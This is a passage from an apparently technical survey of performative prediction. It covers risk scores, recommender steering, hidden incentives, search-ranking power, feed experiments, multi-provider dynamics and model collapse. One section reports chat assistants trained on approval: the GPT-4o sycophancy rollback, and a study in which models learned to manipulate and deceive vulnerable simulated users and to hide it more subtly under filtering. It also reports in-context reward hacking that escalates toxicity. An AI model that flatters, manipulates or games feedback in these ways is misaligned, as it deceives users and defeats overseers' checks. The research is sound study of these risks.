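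Even a real gain of 4.8 points would have a small effect statewide. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, and 11% of them get the high-risk label. If the label helped all of them equally, about 340 more students a year would graduate on time, raising the state's rate by half a percentage point.

Other evidence on early warning systems is also fairly discouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, in which about half the schools adopted such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no difference in suspensions or the share of students with low grades. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to measure graduation properly.

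One likely reason is that a warning helps only if someone acts on it. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first and offered training. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year to DEWS, which ran until 2023. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not prescribe what schools should do about a score and did not systematically record what they did. Without those records, nobody can tell whether schools did little or took steps that didn't work.

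DEWS retrained its models every year on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results were known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16, and schools could see scores for the last three of those groups. If the warnings had raised graduation rates, later models would have assigned lower risk to similar students. The department couldn't have corrected for this without the missing records of who got help.

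### What the schools already predicted

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the school and district, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They used each model to rank about 40,000 students who were not in the training data, and compared the 11% that each ranked as most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

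The school-level model works so well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. In these five schools, more than two-thirds of students are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the school-level model would therefore direct help just as effectively. If a programme adds 5 percentage points to any struggling student's chance of graduating on time, it produces five more on-time graduates per 100 students in either group. But if it instead prevents one in eight dropouts or late graduations, it produces about 4.9 more per 100 students in the individually chosen group, where 39 would otherwise have dropped out or graduated late, and 4 more in the group chosen by the school-level model, where 32 would have. The researchers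 found no evidence that the effect of a label differed between kinds of students, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

The school-level model also misses students who struggle in good schools. About 10% of the students in the test data were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these schools have fewer at-risk students and so more time for each one.

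A state can respond to a school-level score with smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't provide to one student at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions about whole schools or districts offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes." If the state retrained such a score, it would still have the hospital's problem. A school that improved because of extra money would look less in need of it, so it might lose the money.

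## Recommender systems that change what their users choose

A recommender system picks which videos, articles or search results to show each person, usually by predicting what they will click on or watch. People can only click on what the system shows them, and what they watch today may affect what they want next month. A recommender can change its users even if nobody intended it to, whereas hospitals introduce risk scores to change outcomes.

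### Learning and steering

A platform can lower its loss by fitting its present users better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the users, which they call steering.

Suppose a video app predicts whether a user will watch a sports clip. Half of its users watch 80% of these clips and the other half watch 40%. The current rule predicts that everyone will watch, so it is wrong 40% of the time. A new rule predicts "watch" for the first group and "skip" for the second, which reduces the error to 30%. After launch, the app shows the first group much more sport and the second group hardly any, and their viewing rates move to 90% and 20%. The error is now 15%. Of the 25-point improvement, 10 points came from predicting users' existing behavior better and 15 from changing that behavior.

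A developer who looks only at accuracy after launch sees the 15% and may credit the model with all of it. Scoring the new rule on pre-launch data gives 30%, which separates the two parts if nothing else changed.

"Steering" covers unplanned changes as well as deliberate ones. The loss can also be something other than prediction error. If it is the negative of viewing time, the platform can lower it by changing users so that they watch more.

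### When training rewards steering

Ordinary training fits a model to clicks that have already happened. The model's recommendations may still change people, but training doesn't reward it for changing them. Reinforcement learning that maximises engagement over several months does reward changes that make people watch more later, because they raise total engagement.

Krueger and colleagues studied less obvious cases. They say an incentive is present when a behaviour would improve a system's score, and hidden when the training method wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited data and a large enough model. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the loss function stays the same.

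Their first test has a model predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 in every round, the lowest possible without influencing the numbers. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the expected error to about 2.25 in the first round but lowers it to about 1.25 in every later round. Gradient descent doesn't learn to do this because each step reduces only the current error, which is lowest when both predictions are zero.

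The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy whose second prediction drifts above 0.5 by chance gets easier rounds and a better score, so the outer loop duplicates it. Models trained this way in large populations often used the trick, while models trained without the outer loop almost never did.

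In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but costs a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The agents were trained on immediate reward only, so they should have defected, but the outer loop again often produced agents that cooperated. A recommender that behaved this way would give up a click now to make its users more likely to click later.

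The outer loop favored agents that cooperated even when it compared them after every round. This is likely because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to have good scores. Q-learning without an outer loop failed for a similar reason in three of five runs, in which the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Training a system only on immediate results is therefore a less dependable safeguard than it looks.

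Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article, so the recommender could change both users' interests and who stayed. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it made interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience was usually a single type of user.

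The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so it can't show that real readers change this way. It does show that the outer loop made the shifts larger, although when models of equal accuracy were compared, this was true only of those that were right more than 60% of the time. Among less accurate models, those with the outer loop caused less shift than those without it.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a model makes its audience easier to predict, another model gets the benefit. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and comparisons were very frequent. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation. To use it, a real platform would also need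 separate groups of users that don't influence one another.

### Predicting a recommender's effect on preferences

A recommender can still change its users' preferences by accident after the reward for steering them is removed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that developers predict these changes before launch and penalise the unwanted ones during training.

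One method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as another list, x_t. The user's engagement with the item is the dot product u_t·x_t, which is large when the two match. The developer can't observe u_t directly, so they train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate the preferences that would explain each user's next choice. To simulate a new recommender, the developer samples a choice from the network, adds it to the user's history, estimates the next preferences, and repeats.

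The next step is to compare the predicted preferences with a baseline that the developer considers safe. Carroll and colleagues measure the distance as

D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe],

where x_t is what the user picks under the new recommender and u_t^safe is what their preferences would have been under the baseline. If someone who liked only cooking now watches only politics, those videos have high engagement under the new preferences and none under the old ones, so the distance is large.

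They tried two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences that the user would develop with random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised objective gives equal weight to actual engagement and to the value of the same choices under each baseline. These were the average totals over ten steps for 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences formed by random recommendations |
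|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value to them by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced engagement by almost 30% compared with the long-term recommender, and by only about 8% compared with the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company would certainly notice a drop of almost 30%.

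The figures in the table are for a developer who knows exactly how preferences change. When the researchers trained the penalised recommender on their estimated user model instead, it did nearly as well. But for the harmful recommender, the same model overestimated the value of the users' choices under their initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the recommenders in the right order, so it could help a developer choose between them, but it isn't reliable for measuring how much harm one of them does.

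These results come from a simulation in which users with certain preferences were easier to predict, which gave the long-term recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. Real users may not behave this way. The method also requires the developer to assume how preferences lead to choices, and it needs past data from a variety of recommenders, because data from one recommender provides little evidence of what people would do under a very different one.

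### Which changes count as harm

Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. If the baseline is each user's initial preferences, then discovering jazz and coming to love it counts as damage. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer the first, because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

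A baseline of random recommendations allows for some change in preferences, but it isn't neutral. A random selection from a library that is mostly football will show people mostly football. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations moved users towards the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured. They think the ideal baseline would be how people's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it. Nobody can collect data on that, so random recommendations are a practical substitute.

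Asking users afterwards doesn't settle whether a change in their tastes was harmful, because they will judge it by their new tastes. A user who now watches only politics may be glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues treat their baselines as a list of changes that are probably safe, and large departures from them as a reason to investigate. This is a sensible use of the measure, but it relies on people to decide whether a change is harmful, whereas a penalty in the training objective makes that decision automatically.

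### Measuring how far a platform can move people

An outsider can measure a platform's influence without settling what counts as harm. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over a in A of the average over q of E|z_a(q) − z₀(q)|.

Here A is the set of changes under consideration, q is a user or a search, z₀(q) is the outcome under the current algorithm, and z_a(q) is the outcome under the change a. If A covers every rule the platform could deploy and z covers all of its data, performative power also limits the gain from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain conditions,

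PR(θ*) − PR(θ_O) ≤ ξP,

where PR is performative risk, θ* is the rule that best fits the current data, θ_O is the optimal rule, and ξ depends on how quickly the loss changes with the data. A platform with no performative power can only learn.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured part of this power for Google's search engine without Google's help. They built a browser extension that rearranged some search results before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. The rearranging took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable, nearly all of them on Google.

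The first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell by 44%, to 24% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the third, its share fell to about 16%. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down to third place.

For searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the researchers also estimated that the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the box and any advertisements were added above the results. This estimate is less certain because only 3.2% of the recorded searches had a shopping box, and they produced roughly 1,500 clicks across all the arrangements.

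The drop of 19 percentage points from the first swap is a lower bound on performative power over clicks. The definition adds up the changes in individual searches, but comparing averages lets gains in some searches cancel losses in others. Google could also make much larger changes than swapping two links. However, the volunteers may not represent users in general, because the researchers recruited them personally. The European Commission reported a similar effect in Britain for results that dropped two places when it investigated Google for favouring its own shopping service, a case that led to a €2.42 billion fine.

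In every arrangement, whichever result was at the top got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked results only by clicks would therefore keep its current order, whatever that order was. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call all of these rankings close to stable, where a stable ranking is one that retraining would leave unchanged. But Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension put it there, so relevance mattered too.

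### Do feeds change opinions?

Recommender systems can change what people click on much more easily than what they believe. Critics of YouTube have claimed that its recommendations radicalise large numbers of people, either by showing them mostly views they already hold (a "filter bubble") or by offering more and more extreme videos (a "rabbit hole"). In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in four experiments with 8,883 participants.

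For the first three, they built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. In one version, two recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the opposite side. In the other, three took the same side and one the opposite. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately after watching.

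The one-sided recommendations changed what people watched. Liberal videos' share of viewing rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Opinions hardly moved. Most of the estimated shifts were indistinguishable from zero, and the experiments could reliably detect a shift of about 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives became 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative.

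The fourth experiment assigned people to a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and it didn't produce substantial radicalisation either. After an extreme video, YouTube's real recommendations were slightly more moderate on average, contrary to the rabbit-hole pattern.

Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects over months or years, or on a small number of vulnerable people. Still, the result matters for a platform that retrains on clicks, because its data would have become more one-sided even though its users' opinions had barely changed. A developer who inferred opinions from viewing histories would wrongly conclude that users had become polarised.

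A longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find a change in opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Some participants switched feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

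| Outcome | Change after turning the algorithm on | Change after turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

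Across all the questions on policy and current events, turning on the algorithm shifted people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. It had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

The most interesting result is the difference between the two columns. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People who switch to the chronological feed still follow those accounts, so the algorithm's earlier recommendations still affect what they see. This is a real case of the memory that the basic theory leaves out, where the same rule can produce different data depending on which rule came before it. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US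 election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no effect on political attitudes, possibly because a test that only turns an algorithm off can miss effects that last after the switch.

The difference may also exist because the two groups weren't alike to begin with. The algorithmic feed was the default, and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological one. People who avoid the default may react differently when they have to use it, and the evidence on the effect of turning the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 such people.

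Gauthier and colleagues also cite a recent experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This did affect how people felt about the opposing party, so the content that a feed promotes probably matters more than whether an algorithm selects it. These experiments measure how much a feed can change users' opinions, which can happen by accident when its developer is only trying to increase engagement. None of them shows that a platform trained its algorithm to change opinions.

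### Assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants can have the same incentive problem if developers train them on users' reactions. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well on tests with fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used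 to decide whether to launch it did not measure sycophancy.

Much of this was probably learning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it, because people already liked praise and the model became better at giving it. A developer who removed every incentive to steer users could still end up with a model that flatters them, so the distinction between learning and steering doesn't separate good training from bad.

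In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. At that rate, a test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers helped in some cases, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were also language models, so the study shows that this kind of training can reward manipulation but doesn't measure how often it would work on real people.

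A feedback loop can also form without retraining. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied models that read the results of their earlier actions before acting again. For example, a model that writes Twitter posts to increase engagement can look up its previous posts and write a more provocative version, which gets more engagement but is also more toxic. A static test that scores single posts would not detect this escalation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite this work as a case where the harm doesn't appear in a test of accuracy.

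There is now some evidence from real people too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict made people more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. The 50% figure applies to models available in 2025, and newer ones may flatter less, but a developer who trained on ratings like these would still reward the model that had made people less willing to repair their relationships.

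## Several providers learning from the same people

People who dislike a recommender or a chat assistant can stop using it, and its provider then stops getting data from them. If they switch to a rival, the rival learns from them instead. A provider's data therefore depend on which users it has kept and on what other providers offer.

### Users who leave

Start with a single speech recogniser that has 100 users. It gets 10% of requests wrong for 80 of them and 30% wrong for the other 20, who have a less common accent. Each month, a user stays with a probability of one minus their error rate. After five months,

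80 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 47 and 20 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 3.4

users remain. The smaller group has fallen from 20% of users to 6.6%, and average accuracy has risen from 86% to 88.7%. The recogniser itself hasn't changed. A developer who watched only accuracy would see progress while half the users left.

This retention rule comes from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which also includes new users and retraining. With steady arrivals, the size of each group levels off at its arrivals divided by its error rate. If 8 people from the larger group and 2 from the smaller one join each month, the groups settle at 80 and about 6.7 users. The smaller group remains, but makes up 7.7% of users instead of 20%. Retraining can shrink it further, because a model that minimises average loss gives less weight to a group with fewer users. If the error rates move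 to 8% and 40%, the groups move toward 100 and 5 users.

Groups that start equal in size can also become unequal. One of the paper's examples works like a heating service that must choose a single temperature when half of its users want 19 °C and half want 21 °C. The loss is the squared distance from a user's preferred temperature, and a user stays with probability e^(−loss). At 20 °C both groups are equally dissatisfied, so they stay equal in size. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the service's temperature moves towards that group's preference and more of its members stay. At first, its lead grows by about 10% a round. Eventually the service caters almost entirely to that group.

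### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the data. In practice, the developer picks a threshold η and minimises

average of max(0, ℓ − η)²,

where ℓ is the loss on one case. Training then ignores every case with a loss below η and gives the most weight to the cases furthest above it. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only how small a group the guarantee should cover.

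Suppose 90% of the heating service's users want 19 °C and 10% want 21 °C, and loss is the absolute difference in degrees between the temperature a user wants and the one provided. The average loss is lowest at 19 °C, which leaves the smaller group 2 degrees from what it wants. With η at 0.9, the robust method gives 19.92 °C. This reduces the smaller group's loss to 1.08 but raises the average from 0.2 to 0.94.

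Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocompletion. They trained pairs of simple word predictors on 366,361 tweets, with between 10% and 90% of the tweets in African-American English. One predictor in each pair minimised average loss, and the other used the robust method. A thousand online workers each used one of the predictors to retype ten tweets, rated their satisfaction, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

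The robust method raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would stay from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly in the majority group. The minority group's gain in retention halves the share who would leave each round, so with steady arrivals the group would eventually be twice as large. However, the researchers gave workers tweets in a dialect that might not be their own, and asked whether they would stay but didn't observe whether anyone left.

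The method also can't distinguish a badly served group from bad data. Someone who submits nonsense also produces high losses, so training would concentrate on those submissions. If the loss only counts mistakes, the worst-case distribution can consist entirely of misclassified cases, which makes the guarantee loose. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

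Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the method to rules that shift their own data. They proved that repeated robust training converges under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining. They also tested it on artificial data with an 80% majority:

| Training | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
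|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89% | 54% | 83% |
| Robust method | 69% | 67% | 68% |

The minority gained 13 percentage points and the majority lost about 21. Under the retention rule above, with 8 majority and 2 minority arrivals a month, the robust method would raise the minority from about 5% of users to 19%. But total users would fall from about 79 to 32, so most of that change would come from majority users leaving. The majority lost so much because the classifier could draw only a straight boundary, and no single straight boundary suited both groups. A more flexible model might do better.

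### When a rival changes the data

When there are several providers, the distribution map takes all of their rules as input, so provider i receives data from D_i(θ₁, …, θ_n). *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) gives the example of navigation apps. Each app forecasts travel times and recommends routes, drivers follow the recommendations, and the resulting traffic enters every app's data.

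The single lender's stable and optimal rules both have counterparts here:

- In a **stable equilibrium**, each provider's rule has the lowest loss on the data that all the current rules produce. Retraining would change nothing.
- In a **Nash equilibrium**, no provider could lower its loss by switching rules while the others keep theirs, even after counting the effect of the switch on its own data.

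If each provider's loss depends directly on only its own rule, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium when

√(Σ (ε_iβ_i/γ_i)²) < 1.

Here β_i and γ_i describe provider i's loss, as in the single-lender theorem, and ε_i limits how far provider i's data move when any provider changes its rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends other stability results, for online learning algorithms, from one provider to several with essentially the same proof.

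Two lenders can fail this condition even if each would settle down alone. In each round, let both refit their rules as follows:

θ₁ ← μ + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂

θ₂ ← μ + 0.6θ₂ + 0.6θ₁

Suppose μ is 1 and both rules start at 0. If only one lender retrains, its rule moves to 1, 1.6 and then 1.96, and approaches 2.5. If both retrain, both rules move to 1, 2.2 and then 3.64, and reach about 26 after ten rounds. Because the two lenders' influences add up, each change is 1.2 times the previous one, and 1.2 is the left-hand side of the condition. A lender that accurately measured the effect of its own rule would find 0.6 and wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

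Reversing the sign of the rival's influence, from 0.6 to −0.6, doesn't help. The lenders' average then settles immediately, but any gap between them grows by 20% a round.

Narang and colleagues compared the two kinds of equilibrium in a simulation based on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Two companies set prices at 11 locations, starting from a base price of $10. Demand for a company's rides fell when it raised its price and rose when its rival raised its price. The researchers took the starting demand from the ride records, but they assumed that a 50% price increase would reduce demand by 75%.

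Each outcome's score was the companies' combined revenue, less a small penalty for large price changes. The Nash equilibrium reached about 90% of the best possible score, and the stable equilibrium about 83%. The paper calls the best-scoring outcome the "social optimum", but the score leaves out riders' interests, so this is the outcome a monopoly that owned both companies would choose. At most locations, companies that took their rival's influence into account charged more, served fewer riders and earned more than companies that ignored it.

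### Many forecasters of one price

Retraining can also become unpredictable when several forecasters influence one outcome. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, imagine hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. A fund's influence might depend on its capital. In each round, every fund adjusts its model by an amount that depends on its learning rate.

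Under some technical conditions, for any fixed total influence, the funds converge to a stable point if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal. In this model, that point is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate that the funds share, a large enough total influence produces chaos. Piliouras and Yu prove that there is then an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

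Their simulation has each fund divide its weight between two indicators. If p is the weight on one of them, the next weight is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20η(1 + L),

where η is the learning rate and L is the total influence. The stable weight is 0.7. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, a fund that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96. The prediction error becomes chaotic as well.

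The formula also gives the point at which the market stops settling. Near 0.7, each round multiplies a fund's distance from the stable weight by 1 − 0.21u. If η is 0.05 and each fund has an influence of 1, eight funds give a factor of −0.89, so they overshoot the stable weight by less each round and settle. Nine funds give −1.1, so they overshoot by more each round. Adding a ninth fund therefore destabilises the other eight, although none of them has changed how it learns.

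The proof of chaos covers funds that use the same learning rate and start from the same model, which real funds would not do. The result also doesn't require competition, because a single fund with enough influence would behave the same way.

### Which provider serves whom

Competition can also help users, because they can move to a provider that suits them. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) model groups of users who shift towards the provider with the lowest loss for them, while each provider reduces its loss on the users it has.

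Two heating services might start at 19.9 °C and 20.1 °C, with users who want either 19 °C or 21 °C. The users who want 19 °C drift towards the cooler service, and their data lower its temperature further. The services end up at 19 °C and 21 °C, and everyone gets the temperature they want. Dean and colleagues prove that in every asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning one to which the system returns after a small disturbance, each group uses a single provider. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement with the lowest total loss is a stable equilibrium.

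Other stable arrangements can be considerably worse. Let 10% of users want 17 °C, 45% want 19 °C and 45% want 21 °C, with squared distance as the loss:

| Arrangement | Temperatures | Average loss | Loss for the 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service for everyone | 19.7 °C | 1.71 | 7.29 |
| The 17 °C and 19 °C groups share a service | 18.6 °C and 21 °C | 0.33 | 2.68 |
| The 19 °C and 21 °C groups share a service | 17 °C and 20 °C | 0.90 | 0 |

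Both arrangements with two services are stable because no group would gain by switching. Both also improve on a single service. The services' starting temperatures determine which arrangement they reach. The arrangement that is better on average also gives the smallest group the worst service, so specialisation doesn't necessarily protect minorities.

Specialisation also makes a general test set misleading. When users split evenly between 19 °C and 21 °C, a service set to 19 °C has an average loss of 2 across the whole population, compared with 1 for a service set to 20 °C. A developer who chose by that test would pick 20 °C, but no user would prefer that setting if other services offered 19 °C and 21 °C.

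Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020), in *Competing AI*, found the same trade-off using mathematical analysis and experiments on real datasets. Competing predictors specialised in particular groups and became worse for the general population. Users could get worse predictions with too many competitors as well as with too few. Dean and colleagues conclude that more providers help, but they set aside the problem of limited data. Dividing the same users among more providers leaves each with less to learn from, which may explain the difference.

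Being able to leave a provider can also reduce gaming. Dean and colleagues cite a result that people who can choose between competing providers have no incentive to go to the trouble of changing their data. Colombian families had no such choice, because several programmes used the same national poverty score to determine eligibility.

### The same people refused everywhere

Someone who needs a loan or a job can't just choose the best provider, because the provider also has to accept them. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.2³ = 0.8% of these applicants. If the lenders use the same model, all three refuse the same 20%. Each lender's error rate is 20% in both cases, so testing one lender at a time can't reveal the difference.

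Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this pattern "outcome homogenisation" and tests whether shared components cause it. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made it worse, usually more for individuals than for whole groups. Results were mixed for shared foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. How developers adapted the model significantly affected whether the same people got bad results.

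The pattern also appears in commercial products. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses an audit of image, speech and text systems, with three commercial systems for each and eleven datasets. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than independent mistakes would predict. This alone doesn't prove that the companies shared data or models, since some cases are harder than others, though the cause matters little to a person whom every system fails.

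Improving one model may not help a person whom every lender wrongly refuses. A lender could cut its wrongful refusals from 20% to 15% when the only additional people it accepts are those whom another lender already accepts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) finds that firms that all adopt the same, more accurate algorithm won't necessarily make better decisions on average, even if nothing unexpected happens.

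Shared refusals also worsen the selective labels problem. When lenders make different mistakes, an applicant whom one lender refuses may repay a loan from another, and a shared credit record would show it. If every lender wrongly refuses an applicant, there is no repayment record, so retraining can't correct the mistake.

### Users who coordinate their data

Users can also act together to change what a provider learns, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. A small group can have a large effect if it uses a rare signal. For example, suppose a job site trains a model to recognise project managers from 10,000 profiles. A hundred members add the same unusual phrase to their profiles and list their job as project manager. Ten other people use the phrase, and none of them is a project manager. Of the 110 profiles with the phrase, 100, or 91%, are now listed as project managers,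 so a group with 1% of all profiles largely determines how the model classifies anyone who uses the phrase.

The same plan would fail with a common phrase. If 1,000 other people used it, the group would make up only 9% of the cases. The members need to control the recorded outcome as well as the feature. They can easily do this when the outcome is a job title in a profile, but borrowers can't fake having repaid a loan.

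A coordinated group of users can also make a provider's repeated retraining converge faster. Lee and Zrnic point to work by Zhu and colleagues on a collective among otherwise selfish users, where this happens if the collective behaves the same way whatever the provider's rule. The reason is the same as when some applicants ignore the lender's model.

In the example with two lenders, each round multiplied changes by 1.2. If a share α of both lenders' applicants form a collective that always produces the same data, the factor becomes 1.2(1 − α), which is below 1 when α is more than one-sixth. With a fifth of applicants in the collective, the factor is 0.96, so the rules slowly settle. The collective would also strongly influence where they settle. If it changed its outcome by 1, each lender's rule would eventually move by 0.2/(1 − 0.96) = 5, because each lender also responds to the other's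 adjustments.

### Agents that learn from one another

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) stresses that the changing environment each agent learns in includes the other learning agents.

Two delivery agents that choose between a northern and a southern road illustrate the problem. Each road is fast for one van and slow for two. Both agents take the northern road on Monday, find it slow, and learn that the southern road was empty. On Tuesday both switch, so the southern road is slow, and on Wednesday they switch back. A developer who tested either agent on a record of the other's previous choices would find that it picked the faster road every time, even though the two agents together pick the same road every day. If each agent instead switched at random, with a probability of one half after a slow trip, they would take different roads after two more days on average, and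 then neither would have a reason to change.

The agents would then have specialised, much like the heating services. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) reports that competing learners specialised by type of condition, not by group of users, in all six domains it studied. The specialisation index was 0.83 for air quality, where pollution levels fall into clear official categories, and 0.57 for traffic, where conditions change gradually through the day. The differences from the baselines were 16 to 32 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Such extreme values often mean only that repeated runs gave nearly identical results, so they are weak evidence that specialisation would matter much in practice.

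## Language models trained on text from earlier models

A language model can directly change the data used to train later models, because people post its text online and developers collect web text for training. No teacher model corrects this text, as one would in on-policy distillation. Researchers call the damage that can result "model collapse", though they disagree about what the term covers.

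### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the real data follow a bell curve. The first model fits a curve to 100 real points by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those points most probable. Each later model fits its own curve to 100 points drawn from the previous model's curve.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. Points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance is only 99% of the variance of the curve that produced them. After t generations,

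expected variance = 0.99^t × original variance,

which is about 37% of the original after 100 generations. With a million points per generation, the same loss would take a million generations.

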